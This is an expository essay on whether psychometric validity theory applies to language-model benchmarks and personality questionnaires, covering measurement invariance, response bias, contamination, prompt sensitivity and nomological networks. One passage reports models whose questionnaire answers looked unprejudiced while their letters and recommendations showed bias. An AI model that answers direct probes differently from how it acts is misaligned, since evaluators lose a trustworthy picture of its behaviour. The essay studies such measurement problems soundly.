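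However, repeated runs can't show what happens when a capability changes, because the parameters stay the same. Checkpoints have different parameters, but training usually changes many things at once, so a higher score doesn't show which change caused it.

### What counts as a population of models

A claim about differences between test takers needs a defined population. The makers of the Big Five Inventory-2, a standard personality questionnaire, intended it for English-speaking adults and fitted its measurement model to samples of them. Researchers have not defined a comparable population of language models. Sühr and colleagues note that a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face lists about 4,500 models, but that many descend from a few base models. Others have narrow purposes, such as writing code.

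Models with a common ancestor resemble each other, so thousands of them may provide little independent information. For estimating an average score, n models are worth about

n / (1 + (k − 1) ρ)

unrelated ones, where k is the number of descendants of each base model and ρ is the correlation between scores of models with the same base. If 4,500 models came from 20 base models, with 225 descendants each and ρ = 0.9, they would be worth about 22. A latent variable estimated from them might mostly reflect which base models people had chosen to adapt.

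Sampling one model per base would reduce the problem, but someone would still have to decide which base models to include. A researcher comparing products for a law firm has reason to choose a different population than a researcher studying what training does.

The population also changes quickly. Suppose a model is at ξ = 1.5 when its developer releases it, and over the next few months newer models raise the population mean by one standard deviation. If the spread stays the same, the old model is now at 0.5, although it answers every question as before. In Borsboom's example, John's position changes in the same way, without any change in John. The shift matters little for a ranking, but a developer who says that a model reasons well usually means something that doesn't depend on which other models have been released.

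### Measurement invariance and the GPT-4 experiment

A population is also necessary for checking whether a test works in the same way for people and for language models. The standard condition is measurement invariance, which Sühr and colleagues take from the psychometrician William Meredith:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y), for every score, every level y and every group g

F is the distribution of scores. As in the earlier definition of an unbiased test, this distribution doesn't depend on the group once the level of the attribute is fixed. Suppose a reasoning test has a loading of 8 in both groups, but an intercept of 71 for language models and 60 for people. Language models would then score 11 points higher on average than people with the same level of reasoning, so the same score would indicate different levels of reasoning in the two groups.

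Researchers often test weaker conditions first. Configural invariance requires only that the same items go with the same factors in both groups. Metric invariance adds the requirement of equal loadings, and strong invariance adds equal intercepts. Comparing average levels of the attribute across groups generally requires strong invariance.

Sühr and colleagues illustrate the problem with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. They gave a June 2023 version the 60-item Big Five Inventory-2 one hundred times. For each item, GPT-4 chose one of five answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, with its earlier answers included in its context. The researchers counted refusals as neutral answers. They then looked for five components in the answers, one for each Big Five trait, and compared the result with published figures for 470 people.

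Their example is an item about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, which should reflect open-mindedness and little else. These are its loadings:

| Component | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-mindedness | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.04 | −0.21 |
| Extraversion | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| Agreeableness | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Neuroticism | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The square of an item's loading on a component is the share of the item's variance that the component accounts for. Open-mindedness accounts for 36% (0.60²) of the variance among people and about 6% (0.25²) among GPT-4's runs. The five components together account for about 42% among people and 18% among the runs. The researchers conclude that the item can't be used to measure the personality of language models.

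The experiment does not support such a broad conclusion, because it compares differences between people with differences between runs of one model. A hundred runs correspond to one person answering the questionnaire a hundred times, and those answers need not show the Big Five structure either. Eighteen items had to be left out because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. In a person, such consistent answers might indicate a stable trait, but an analysis of variation can't use them.

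The correlations between GPT-4's answers also depended on the procedure. If each item had come in a new conversation, the random choices behind the answers would have been independent. Whatever GPT-4's personality, its answers to different items would then have been uncorrelated across runs, apart from chance. Any real structure in the results must therefore come from earlier answers affecting later ones.

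Standardised loadings also pose a statistical difficulty because, like the correlations discussed earlier, they shrink when the attribute varies less. Suppose, to simplify, that only open-mindedness and random noise affect the item. If open-mindedness varied about a third as much between GPT-4's runs as between people, with the same effect on answers and the same noise, the loading would fall from 0.60 to 0.25, even though the item would still be measurement-invariant.

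Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is open to dispute, but say they did so because treating models as individuals would require a representative sample. They also cite their group's earlier study, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, which created variation in other ways, such as by telling a model to answer as a particular character. The human five-factor structure did not appear there either. The GPT-4 result is best read as showing that human loadings can't be assumed to hold for a model's runs.

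Sühr and colleagues call it an "ontological error" to treat a language model's score on a human test as a measurement of the human trait without validating the test again. They also say that nobody can prove that language models lack personality, so the claim they criticize lacks enough evidence but could still turn out to be true. On the causal theory, the error would be ontological, meaning a mistake about what exists, only if the model lacked the trait.

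### Comparing many models with many people

A fairer comparison sets differences between models beside differences between people. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 language models, each item in a new conversation, and used the answers of 20,993 people. They wanted to separate traits from response bias, the tendency to prefer one end of the scale whatever the item is about. Their model of an answer is

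x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ the trait, b the bias and ε noise. The sign k is +1 for ordinary items, such as "I worry about things", and −1 for reversed ones, such as "I keep my cool". A test taker's average is then θ + b on ordinary items and 2m − θ + b on reversed ones. A strong trait pushes the two averages in opposite directions, while a strong bias pushes them in the same direction. If trait and bias are unrelated, the covariance of the two averages is

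σ_b² − σ_θ²

so it is negative when traits vary more than bias, and positive when bias varies more.

For example, a language model that averages 4.0 on ordinary items and 3.6 on reversed ones, on a scale from 1 to 5, has an estimated trait of 3 + (4.0 − 3.6)/2 = 3.2 and a bias of (4.0 + 3.6)/2 − 3 = 0.8. The model mostly agrees with items regardless of their content, so it seems anxious if one looks only at the ordinary items.

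Across the five traits, the correlations between the two averages ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among language models. Response bias accounted for 9–16% of the variance between people and 81–90% of the variance between models. Five models gave the same answer to every item, but leaving them out did not change the sign of any correlation. The ten proprietary models, the most capable in the sample, were less biased than the other models but still more biased than people overall.

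*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) objects to using invariance as a standard for language models, because questionnaires often fail invariance tests even between human cultures. That is a good reason not to read much into a small difference in loadings, but it does not explain a correlation that is strongly negative in people and strongly positive in models.

Meyer and colleagues conclude that the apparent profiles are not properties of the models. But a tendency to agree is also a property of a model, and it affects the model's scores. On the causal theory, the questionnaire may be valid for this tendency. On the lenient reading of the causal condition, it may even be valid for neuroticism, if some of the remaining 10–19% of the variance comes from that trait. It would still be a very poor measure of neuroticism, and the decomposition alone can't show whether the remainder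 comes from neuroticism or from some other tendency that depends on what the items say.

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) looked for the dimensions on which models do differ. They gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the questionnaire scores. Models at one end of this component were more likely to endorse statements about inner experience, such as bodily sensations, and less likely to give socially desirable answers. A preference for one end of the response scale, regardless of content, would not produce this pattern. But ratings of the items' content explained only 22.1% of the variance in how strongly items were related to the component, so much of its meaning remains unclear.

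Models from the same company were often far apart on this component. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 differed by a similar amount. Plisiecki and colleagues suspect that the later stages of training produce the dimension, but they compared only finished models, so they can't show this. They propose testing checkpoints saved during training to see whether training moves a single model along the dimension that separates different models.

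Some researchers create variation by asking a model to play different people. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure in which a model receives a real person's answers to one questionnaire and predicts that person's answers to others. The procedure uses data from 272 people to test whether the predicted answers correlate as the real ones do. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), models that simulated particular people often reached configural invariance with humans on the Big Five. These results can show that a model has learned which human traits go together, but not that it has those traits, because the variation comes from the person it is told to imitate.

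Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, treated each of 17 models as an individual and compared its scores on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality with its behaviour. Scores on the different questionnaires correlated roughly as they do in people, with a rank correlation of 0.47 between sexism and racism, for example. But with only 17 models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0 to 0.8.

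The questionnaire scores did not match behaviour. Jung and colleagues had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and give advice on moral dilemmas. The scores' correlations with the corresponding behaviour were weakly positive at best. For sexism and racism they were negative, so models that gave less prejudiced answers tended to behave in more prejudiced ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash got a low sexism score, but its letters for women emphasised warmth and generosity. If one attribute had been the main cause of both the answers and the behaviour, the correlations should have been positive. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions about women or race may trigger safeguards that a request for a letter does not.

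Each questionnaire had only one matching task, so a different task might have given a different result. Jung and colleagues also chose not to use factor analysis because, they argued, nobody knows what a proper sample of language models would be. The same doubt applies to their correlations, which might have been different with 17 other models. The result for Gemini 2.5 Flash doesn't depend on the sample, since the model's low sexism score failed to predict its letters whatever population it belongs to.

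## Tracing the path from attribute to score

The causal definition does not specify how differences in an attribute affect the scores. Borsboom and colleagues (2004) leave that to validation, where they want researchers to study the processes through which the attribute affects the scores instead of how it relates to other attributes. Psychologists call the steps a test taker takes from item to answer the response process. A theory of these steps usually predicts which items people will get wrong, so researchers can test it against the answers.

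### Four rules for a balance scale

Developmental psychologists have a task that suits this kind of research. A child looks at a beam with evenly spaced pegs on either side of a pivot. The experimenter holds the beam still, puts some weights on one peg on each side, and asks which side will go down when the beam is let go, or whether it will balance. The correct method is to multiply the weight on each side by its distance from the pivot and compare the products.

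The American psychologist Robert Siegler proposed that children use one of four rules:

- Rule I: the side with more weight goes down, and equal weights balance.
- Rule II: the same, except that if the weights are equal, the side with the greater distance goes down.
- Rule III: consider both weight and distance, and guess if one side has more weight and the other has more distance.
- Rule IV: multiply weight by distance.

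Three items are enough to tell the rules apart fairly well. In the table, "4 at 2" means four weights on the second peg from the pivot.

| Item | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: left 3 at 2, right 3 at 4 | Balance | Right | Right | Right |
| B: left 4 at 2, right 2 at 3 | Left | Left | Guess | Left |
| C: left 3 at 1, right 2 at 4 | Left | Left | Guess | Right |

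A child who gets only item B right is probably using Rule I, and one who misses only item C is probably using Rule II. Less obviously, children who use Rule III should do worse on items like B than children who use the simpler Rule I, because Rule III users guess among three possible answers and are right about a third of the time.

On a test with equal numbers of the three kinds of item, children using Rules I to IV should get about 33%, 67%, 56% and 100% right. Rule III is more advanced than Rule II but earns a lower total. Differences in the rule cause differences in the total, so the test meets the causal condition, but ranking children by their totals would put the Rule II and Rule III groups in the wrong order. A researcher who understands the response process can look at the pattern of answers instead.

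Siegler's method assigned children to rules by a criterion that Jansen and van der Maas (1997), in *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis*, considered arbitrary. They replaced it with latent class analysis, in which the latent variable is a set of categories. Each child belongs to one class, and within a class the answers to different items are unrelated. The model gives the probability of each pattern of right and wrong answers as

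P(x) = Σ_c π_c Π_i p_ic^(x_i) (1 − p_ic)^(1 − x_i)

Here π_c is the share of children in class c, p_ic is the probability that a child in that class gets item i right, and x_i is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose that 40% of children use Rule I, 30% Rule II, 10% Rule III and 20% Rule IV. Children are sometimes careless, so suppose also that they answer correctly with probability 0.9 when their rule gives the right answer, 0.1 when it gives a wrong one, and one third when they guess. About 32% of the children should then get only item B right, and about 91% of those children would be using Rule I.

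In practice, researchers know neither the shares nor the probabilities. They fit models with different numbers of classes, find out how many classes are needed to fit the data, and compare the estimated probabilities with those the rules predict. Jansen and van der Maas did this with two data sets, the first from 484 pupils in Grades 7 and 8. If one of the necessary classes matched none of the rules, the theory would have missed a way of answering.

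A good match still doesn't prove that children apply rules. *The balance-scale task revisited* (2015) compares a rule-based model with a rival in which children combine weight and distance into a weighted sum. A child might, for example, count each extra weight as 2 and each extra step of distance as 1. On item C, the left side gets 2 for its extra weight and the right side gets 3 for its extra distance, so the child correctly chooses the right. The child also gets items A and B right, and so appears to use Rule IV. An item with 5 weights at distance 2 on the left and 3 weights at distance 4 on the right would reveal the difference. The products are 10 and 12, so the right side goes down, but the child would choose the left because it gets 4 and the right gets 2.

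### Eyesight, anxiety and lawn mowers

A child who can't see the pegs clearly will also make mistakes on the balance scale, so the causal definition makes the balance scale a valid test of eyesight. The objection that Larroulet Philippi raised with exams and air pollution therefore applies here too.

Borsboom accepts that a test can be valid for more than one attribute. In his dissertation, he says that IQ tests are valid for dyslexia, motivation and reading ability as well as intelligence. He also imagines comparing the genetic quality of grass seeds by how tall the grass grows. If a gardener has just mown half the lawn, the height also depends on where the gardener mowed, and the test is then valid for the presence of lawn mowers.

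In his view, testers single out one attribute by making sure the others do not vary or have no effect. They can leave people with dyslexia out of the sample, or tell people taking a personality questionnaire that there are no correct answers, so that they feel less need to make a good impression. By the same method, testers could in principle use a verbal IQ test to measure dyslexia if they could find people who differed only in dyslexia.

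This reply is consistent, but it still implies that a survey of leisure travel is a valid test of intelligence. Larroulet Philippi points out that researchers care how many causal steps separate an attribute from the score, because other influences enter at each step. Suppose intelligence correlates 0.5 with school results, school results 0.5 with income, and income 0.5 with spending on leisure travel. If each affects only the next, intelligence and travel spending correlate 0.125, and intelligence accounts for less than 2% of the variance in travel spending.

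Borsboom's reply also fits poorly with another passage in the same chapter. There he describes a test as a gateway from the world to us that conveys the effect of the intended attribute and "blocks the influence of many other attributes". He says this is the property we are interested in. An intelligence test biased by vocabulary doesn't block the influence of vocabulary, so it partly lacks this property. Yet he holds that bias has no direct bearing on validity.

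Taken literally, the two claims conflict. A test can block more or fewer influences, so if blocking were part of validity, validity would come in degrees, which Borsboom denies. He could treat the gateway as a description of good measurement and keep the bare definition for validity, but then the definition can't identify the one attribute that a test is for. Newton observes that a test can be "both valid and useless for measuring" on this definition, and adds that Borsboom and his colleagues are quite happy with that.

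Research on response processes suggests a repair, which is to require that the attribute affect the scores along the path that the theory of the test describes. Rule use affects a child's answer by determining what the child compares, while poor eyesight affects whether the child sees the pegs. The travel survey also fails this requirement as a test of intelligence, since nobody has a theory that people use their intelligence to report their holidays. The repair works less well for causes that act on the same steps as the attribute. For example, anxiety may take up working memory that the child needs for multiplying, and it would then affect the answer in much the same way as a lower ability to multiply.

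Statistical models do not reliably separate such causes either. *A causal theory of error scores* (2024) observes that researchers think hard about what the latent variable represents but usually leave the error variables uninterpreted, although many assumptions of test theory are really assumptions about error. One of these is that whatever else affects the scores affects each test separately. Suppose instead that a second cause A affects all of them:

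X_i = a_i + λ_i ξ + γ_i A + e_i

If ξ and A are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, the covariance between tests i and j is λ_i λ_j + γ_i γ_j. The four benchmarks from earlier have loadings of 8, 6, 5 and 4. If A is familiarity with exam questions and has half as much effect as ξ on every benchmark, each covariance rises by a quarter. The three products that should be equal under the one-factor model all rise from 960 to 1,500. The model still fits perfectly, but its latent variable is now a mixture of reasoning and familiarity. To detect the mixture, researchers would need something that changed one without changing the other in proportion.

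### Eronen's weaker condition

Eyesight is a problem because Borsboom makes the causal condition sufficient for validity as well as necessary. Eronen (2024), in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*, makes it only necessary, so that an outcome is a valid measure of an attribute only if the attribute causally affects the outcome. Eyesight can meet this condition without being something the balance scale measures.

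Eronen relies on the interventionist theory of causation, which also requires that the intervention work only through the supposed cause. For example, a drug that made patients calmer and also improved their eyesight would not show that calmness raises test scores.

Eronen argues that much of psychology cannot show that it meets even this weak condition, because its concepts are so unclear. His example is "impaired concentration", a symptom of several mental disorders. Patients use the phrase for going blank, having intrusive thoughts and drifting off topic. These experiences have different causes and effects, and each may lead people to agree with different questionnaire items. Two patients could then have the same total score for different reasons, and a treatment that stopped intrusive thoughts would lower only one patient's score. Eronen concludes that such a questionnaire does not measure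 impaired concentration, because no single attribute causes the answers.

Statistics can't reliably show how many attributes produce a set of test scores. Scores on different intelligence tests are positively correlated, and psychologists have long explained this by a single general factor. Han van der Maas and colleagues have proposed instead that separate abilities strengthen one another as a child develops, which Eronen thinks explains the correlations at least as well. Methods that search data for causes need strong assumptions or a good deal of prior causal knowledge, and psychologists usually have neither.

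Eronen thinks psychological tests can still be useful when their scores correlate with something that matters. A barometer, for example, predicts storms without causing them. Similarly, people's ratings of their own happiness often predict better than economic variables whether they will change jobs or move house. Eronen calls this "soft measurement", in contrast to the "hard measurement" of physics, where the causal condition applies. He recommends using Kane's approach to judge soft measurement one use at a time, and asking people how they understood the questions.

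His argument refutes the claim that the questionnaire measures one thing, but not the claim that what it measures causes the score. If going blank, intrusive thoughts and drifting off topic all affect the answers, then each of them is a cause of the score. Psychologists can sometimes solve this problem by dividing the concept, as Siegler did when he replaced a general ability to reason about proportions with four specific rules.

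"Reasoning" in language models could need dividing in the same way, since it may cover deduction, arithmetic, planning and the reuse of worked examples. A developer could raise a model's score on a reasoning benchmark by improving only its reuse of worked examples, and would probably still announce that the model reasons better.

### Rival causes of a benchmark score

When a language model takes a benchmark, it receives each question inside a prompt, often with several answer options, and produces text. A program then extracts an answer from the text and compares it with the answer key. At each step, something other than the intended capability can affect the score.

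| Rival cause | How researchers can change it |
|---|---|
| The model met the questions in training | Write new questions of the same kind |
| The model practised the task format | Give every model the same practice |
| The answer options contain cues | Remove the question and keep the options |
| The model prefers certain positions | Move the right answer |
| The prompt has a particular wording or layout | Reword it or change the layout |
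| The key or the scoring program is wrong | Have experts check the answers |

These experiments change the rivals, not the capability. They can show that a rival affects the score, and sometimes by how much. The rest of the score may come from reasoning or from a rival that nobody has thought of.

Developers often deal with the first rival explanation by searching for overlaps between training and benchmark material instead of running an experiment. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a search that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from twelve groups of benchmarks, or about five million pairs. It checked for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. Such a search covers only the training material included in it. If a developer starts from an existing model, that model may already have been trained on the benchmark questions.

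Searching for identical passages can miss benchmark contamination in a model's training data. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reviews evidence that benchmark questions can enter training data directly, as paraphrases, or through datasets derived from the benchmark. In 2023 Yang and colleagues trained a model with 13 billion parameters on paraphrased test questions, and it scored about as well as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Searches for matching text did not catch the paraphrases. The experiment shows how much deliberate contamination can raise a score, but not how much of any other model's score comes from contamination.

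### Giving every model the same practice

Developers can also train a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark without using any of its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They argue that it distorts comparisons between models, though they don't regard it as malpractice.

They tested more than fifty models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Among models trained with similar amounts of computing power, those from after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU than older ones, and about 17 points higher on GSM8K. Developers seemed to have learned to get more ability from the same computing power.

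Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same further training on material relevant to each benchmark and retested them. The newer models' advantage largely disappeared, and the researchers report that scores then rose with computing power in the same way for old and new models.

In a simple model, the original gap between newer and older models is

gap = λ Δξ + τ ΔT

where Δξ is the difference in the capability, ΔT is the difference in practice, and λ and τ are their effects on the score. Equal further practice is meant to bring ΔT close to zero. Since the gap then also fell close to zero, most of the original gap seems to have come from practice.

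This assumes that the further training did not change the capability. If it taught the older models some general mathematics that the newer ones already knew, it would have closed the gap by reducing Δξ. For MMLU, another of their experiments makes this less likely. Two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, are usually scored by comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to the full text of each answer, so the model never has to choose a letter. Newer models had no clear advantage on these until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's lettered format, so they were apparently better at that format. This explanation doesn't apply to GSM8K, which has no answer options, and further training on mathematics problems may well teach some mathematics.

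The adjustment also affected claims about emergence, in which a capability seems to be absent from small models and to appear suddenly in larger ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that these jumps largely vanished once all the models had received the same practice, and that accuracy on MMLU began to rise at much smaller model sizes. One explanation is that the small models already knew some of the answers but could not give them in the required format. If so, MMLU did not measure their knowledge before the practice, because what they knew could not affect their scores.

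Practice tasks can also make it hard to tell whether a model has learned anything general. *GDPevo* (2026) describes a benchmark for AI agents meant to improve with experience of business tasks. An agent may improve by reusing a template if the practice tasks demonstrate the procedure that the test requires. If the practice tasks are unrelated to the test, failure to improve doesn't show that the agent can't learn. The benchmark therefore spreads the rules of a business over the practice tasks and combines them differently in the test tasks. It has 24 groups of tasks, each with five for practice and five for testing. An agent that improves on such a test must have done more than copy a whole procedure, although it may still have learned only the rules of that business.

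### Taking away the right answer

A model that has memorised a question may recognise the right option without working anything out. In 2025 Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco tested this by replacing the right option with "none of the others". A model could still succeed by ruling out the wrong options, but it could no longer recognise the answer.

Every model did worse, losing on average 57% of its original score on MMLU, which is public, and 50% on a private set of university entrance questions. Losses for individual models ranged from 10% to 93%. Scores also fell more on questions in their original language than on manual translations. The researchers interpret the larger losses on public and original-language questions as signs of contamination.

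The size of the drop does not show how much the models had memorised, because the change also makes the task harder. Someone who can recognise the right answer may not know why every other option is wrong. A model may also tend to choose a specific answer over "none of the others". The large drop on private questions suggests that such effects matter, because those questions are much less likely to have been in the training data. The comparison between public and private questions is better evidence of contamination, but the gap is only 7 percentage points, and the two sets may differ in other ways.

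### Answer cues, answer order and prompts

Answer options alone can help a model choose the right answer. In 2024 Balepur and colleagues gave four language models the options from three benchmarks without the questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did better than always choosing the most common answer letter would have, by as much as 33 percentage points. Some of this advantage may again come from memory, and some from inferring the likely question. A model that infers the question is arguably reasoning, though not about the problem the benchmark's makers intended.

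This result doesn't show how much the cues contribute when the question is present, because a model that can answer the question may not need them. Researchers could find out by rewriting the options to remove the cues and measuring how much the ordinary score falls.

The effect of answer order is easier to isolate. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues gave MMLU to a Llama model with 30 billion parameters, which got about 53% right with the options in their usual order. It got 68% when they moved every right answer to position A, and 41% when they moved them all to position D. The model and the content of the questions were the same each time, so the 27-point difference must come from position.

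A preference for position A does not necessarily give the model an unfair advantage on the ordinary benchmark. If right answers are spread evenly over the four positions, the preference helps on some questions and hurts on others. Zheng and colleagues' results for the four positions average about 53%, the same as the usual score. But that score may understate the model's knowledge if the preference led it to pick A on questions it could otherwise have answered correctly. Two models with the same knowledge and different preferences could then get different scores.

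Scoring errors limit scores in a more predictable way. Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error, such as a wrong key or an unclear question. If the key were wrong for all of these, a model that knew every answer would score about 93.5%. A model that scored higher would have to reproduce some of the errors, which would suggest it had seen the key.

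The layout of a prompt can affect the score more than any of these factors. Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023 that small formatting changes, such as different spacing or punctuation between the parts of a prompt, could change the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model by up to 76 percentage points on the same task. The models in these experiments on options and prompts are all old now, and the effects may be much smaller in current ones.

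Researchers can measure how much a score depends on the prompt, but they also have to decide which prompts to base the score on. An average over many prompt layouts describes how the model does for users who phrase their requests in different ways, while the score with the best layout is better evidence of what the model can do when someone asks in the right way.

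## Giving a capability meaning by its relations instead of its existence

A researcher who has ruled out leaked questions, answer cues and prompt effects still has to explain the rest of a reasoning score. On the causal theory, the benchmark measures reasoning only if part of that remainder comes from a real attribute. Cronbach and Meehl instead held that a construct such as "reasoning" gets its meaning from its place in a theory, a network of laws they called a nomological network.

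### Theory above, data below

One can picture the account as two diagrams, one above the other. The upper diagram shows constructs and the relations that a theory predicts among them. The lower one shows tests and the correlations that researchers observe. In Borsboom's example, the theory says that more intelligent people tend to know more and to commit fewer crimes:

| Predicted relation between constructs | Observed correlation between measures |
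|---|---|
| Intelligence and general knowledge: positive | IQ score and knowledge test: 0.5 |
| Intelligence and criminal behaviour: negative | IQ score and months in prison: −0.4 |

The observations match the predictions, which a causal theorist would treat as some evidence that the IQ test measures intelligence. On the network account, the test's validity consists in this match.

The two accounts differ because Borsboom and colleagues care about what a word refers to, whereas a network supplies only its meaning. Borsboom uses the philosopher Gottlob Frege's example of "the morning star" and "the evening star", which have different meanings but both refer to the planet Venus. A word can also have a meaning but refer to nothing, so on the network account a test can measure attitudes even if attitudes do not exist.

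The idea came from the logical positivists, philosophers who distrusted claims about unobservable things and wanted to explain scientific terms without relying on such claims. Carl Hempel compared a scientific theory to a net in which constructs are the knots, laws are the threads, and observations hold the edges in place. Cronbach and Meehl did not say clearly whether constructs stand for anything real, and Borsboom notes that early readers interpreted their position both ways.

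### Too many concepts fit the description

Borsboom's main objection is that psychologists' networks are too loose to pick out one concept. If intelligence is whatever goes with more general knowledge and less crime, then reading ability and years of schooling probably qualify too. A theory in physics may be detailed enough that only one quantity has all the right relations, but he thinks no theory in psychology is that detailed.

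A short calculation shows how loose the example is. Suppose that general knowledge and months in prison correlate −0.2 with each other. Together they then account for about 34% of the variance in any variable that has the two correlations in the table. If R² is this share, two variables with exactly the same place in the network can have a correlation as low as

r_min = 2R² − 1

Here the lowest possible correlation between two variables that fit is about −0.31, so both could fit the description of intelligence perfectly even if people high on one tended to be low on the other. To guarantee a correlation of at least 0.80 between any two variables that fit, the rest of the network would have to account for 90% of the variance in each. Even a perfect correlation would not make them the same attribute, as the thunder and lightning example showed.

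Borsboom also thinks the account puts the steps of research in the wrong order. Psychologists should be able to suspect that a test measures intelligence before anyone has found laws connecting intelligence with other constructs, because such laws are usually the result of research. Schimmack observes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that, in practice, few researchers use networks to quantify construct validity, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

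Someone who takes "intelligence" to refer to a real attribute can still use a network. A bad mismatch between theory and data shows that something is wrong, and a good match supports the theory. On this view, though, the match is only evidence of validity.

### Freiesleben's argument against requiring existence

Freiesleben argues that the network account is the best one available for language models. He begins with the existence condition, which he finds hard to defend for these models because it is unclear to him what it would mean for one to possess reasoning rather than just behave in ways that resemble human reasoning. Anyone who says that the capability exists therefore needs strong evidence, and he considers three ways a causal theorist might respond.

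One response is that researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study what the internal parts of a neural network do, might find a part that produces reasoning. Freiesleben answers that they have mostly explained narrow things, such as how models store facts about Paris, represent the Golden Gate Bridge or add numbers. He would be convinced only if they could reliably link structures inside a model to complex capabilities such as reasoning.

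This answer shows that the evidence is missing, but the capability may still exist. Researchers may also be able to find out whether the same internal operations help a model in both law and mathematics before they can explain the whole model.

A stricter causal theorist could accept that nobody has shown such capabilities to exist, and stop saying that benchmarks measure them. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, because people use words like "reasoning" to describe, predict and evaluate what models do, and these words are useful regardless of what exists inside the model. Their usefulness is a good reason to keep using them, but it doesn't justify saying that benchmarks measure capabilities. A firm can say that models with high reasoning scores usually handle contracts well, and it doesn't have to claim that the scores measure anything.

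The causal theorist's remaining response is that a capability just is the corresponding behaviour, which certainly exists. Freiesleben replies that one kind of behaviour generally does not cause another. A model that does well at working out what people believe may also do well on logic problems, but its success at one does not cause its success at the other. Without causes, the causal theorist's diagram becomes a Bayesian network, which shows only how some variables help predict others. Freiesleben concludes that this weakened causal account is much the same as a nomological network. This is his strongest reply, because removing causes from the causal theory leaves little of the original position.

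Freiesleben prefers networks to Kane's argument-based approach because they define what a construct means, while Kane mostly explains how to justify conclusions about it. He points out that Kane himself thought conclusions about theoretical constructs usually require a network. He also allows that the approaches can be combined, with a network for the theory, Kane's method for the uses of the scores, and causal claims where researchers can support them.

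Freiesleben replies to Borsboom's objection that the looseness comes from the difficulty of testing people. Psychologists can rarely give the same participants tests of dozens of constructs, but a researcher can easily run more benchmarks on the same language models. Freiesleben also cites work that characterises the meanings of words by their relations to other words in large collections of text.

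More benchmarks help if they add information, because they raise R² in the formula above. But they help separate two capabilities only if they relate differently to each. If reasoning and knowledge both correlate 0.7 with every other benchmark, a thousand more such benchmarks will leave them in the same place in the network. Freiesleben's answer therefore depends on whether language models' capabilities have distinguishable patterns of relations.

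### Reasoning in a theory of human abilities

Freiesleben takes his example of a network from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human cognitive abilities. It arranges them in three levels:

- At the bottom are narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence, judging a syllogism or planning several steps ahead.
- In the middle are broad capabilities, such as reasoning, working memory, processing speed and visual processing.
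- At the top is a general factor, *g*, which accounts for the positive correlations among the capabilities.

Many benchmark makers start with a capability and write questions for it, which makes it easy to overlook part of the capability. Freiesleben wants them to draw the network first. For reasoning, they would list the tasks it includes, decide how much each counts, and predict how reasoning relates to other capabilities. In his example, reasoning should be positively related to working memory and unrelated to emotional intelligence.

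Researchers then build a benchmark for each task. They check that its items represent the task, that it agrees with other benchmarks for the same task, and that its scores predict any practical outcome they want to forecast with it, such as how well a model fills in tax forms. The reasoning score is a weighted average of the task scores. If sequences count for 40% and syllogisms and planning for 30% each, a model that scores 90, 80 and 60 on them gets 36 + 24 + 18 = 78.

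Finally, the researchers check how capability scores correlate across many models. They have convergent evidence if the correlations predicted by the network appear, and discriminant evidence if constructs that are distinct in the network show clearly weaker correlations or none. Suppose that reasoning scores correlate 0.65 with working memory and 0.60 with emotional intelligence. The benchmark then has good convergent evidence but poor discriminant evidence, so it may reflect something much broader than reasoning.

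Freiesleben acknowledges that the theory describes people, and that reasoning may relate differently to the other capabilities of language models. He cites studies in which models did extremely well on reasoning and very badly on working memory. He would still begin with the human theory, because people who hear that a model can reason expect of it what they would expect of a person who reasons well. Using a network from human psychology keeps the technical meaning of "reasoning" close to its ordinary meaning.

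Freiesleben's procedure is weakest when the predictions fail. Either the benchmarks or the network could be wrong, and the correlations alone do not show which. He would usually suspect the benchmarks first, since researchers have only recently begun to validate them carefully. But if researchers replaced benchmarks until the correlations resembled those found in humans, the resemblance would be due more to how they selected the benchmarks than to the models.

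Changing the network creates a different problem, because it changes what "reasoning" means. Two laboratories with different networks could both report that their models reason well but mean different things. Researchers could limit both problems by publishing the network before they test any models and stating which results would make them abandon it.

### When researchers checked the relations

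*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes a similar attempt that Ilić and Gignac made in 2024. They took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed redundant ones to leave 591, and assigned the leaderboard's tasks to abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, including fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. No factor model that kept these abilities separate fitted the scores acceptably. The one that did fit had a single factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge, and a general factor that affected every task and accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

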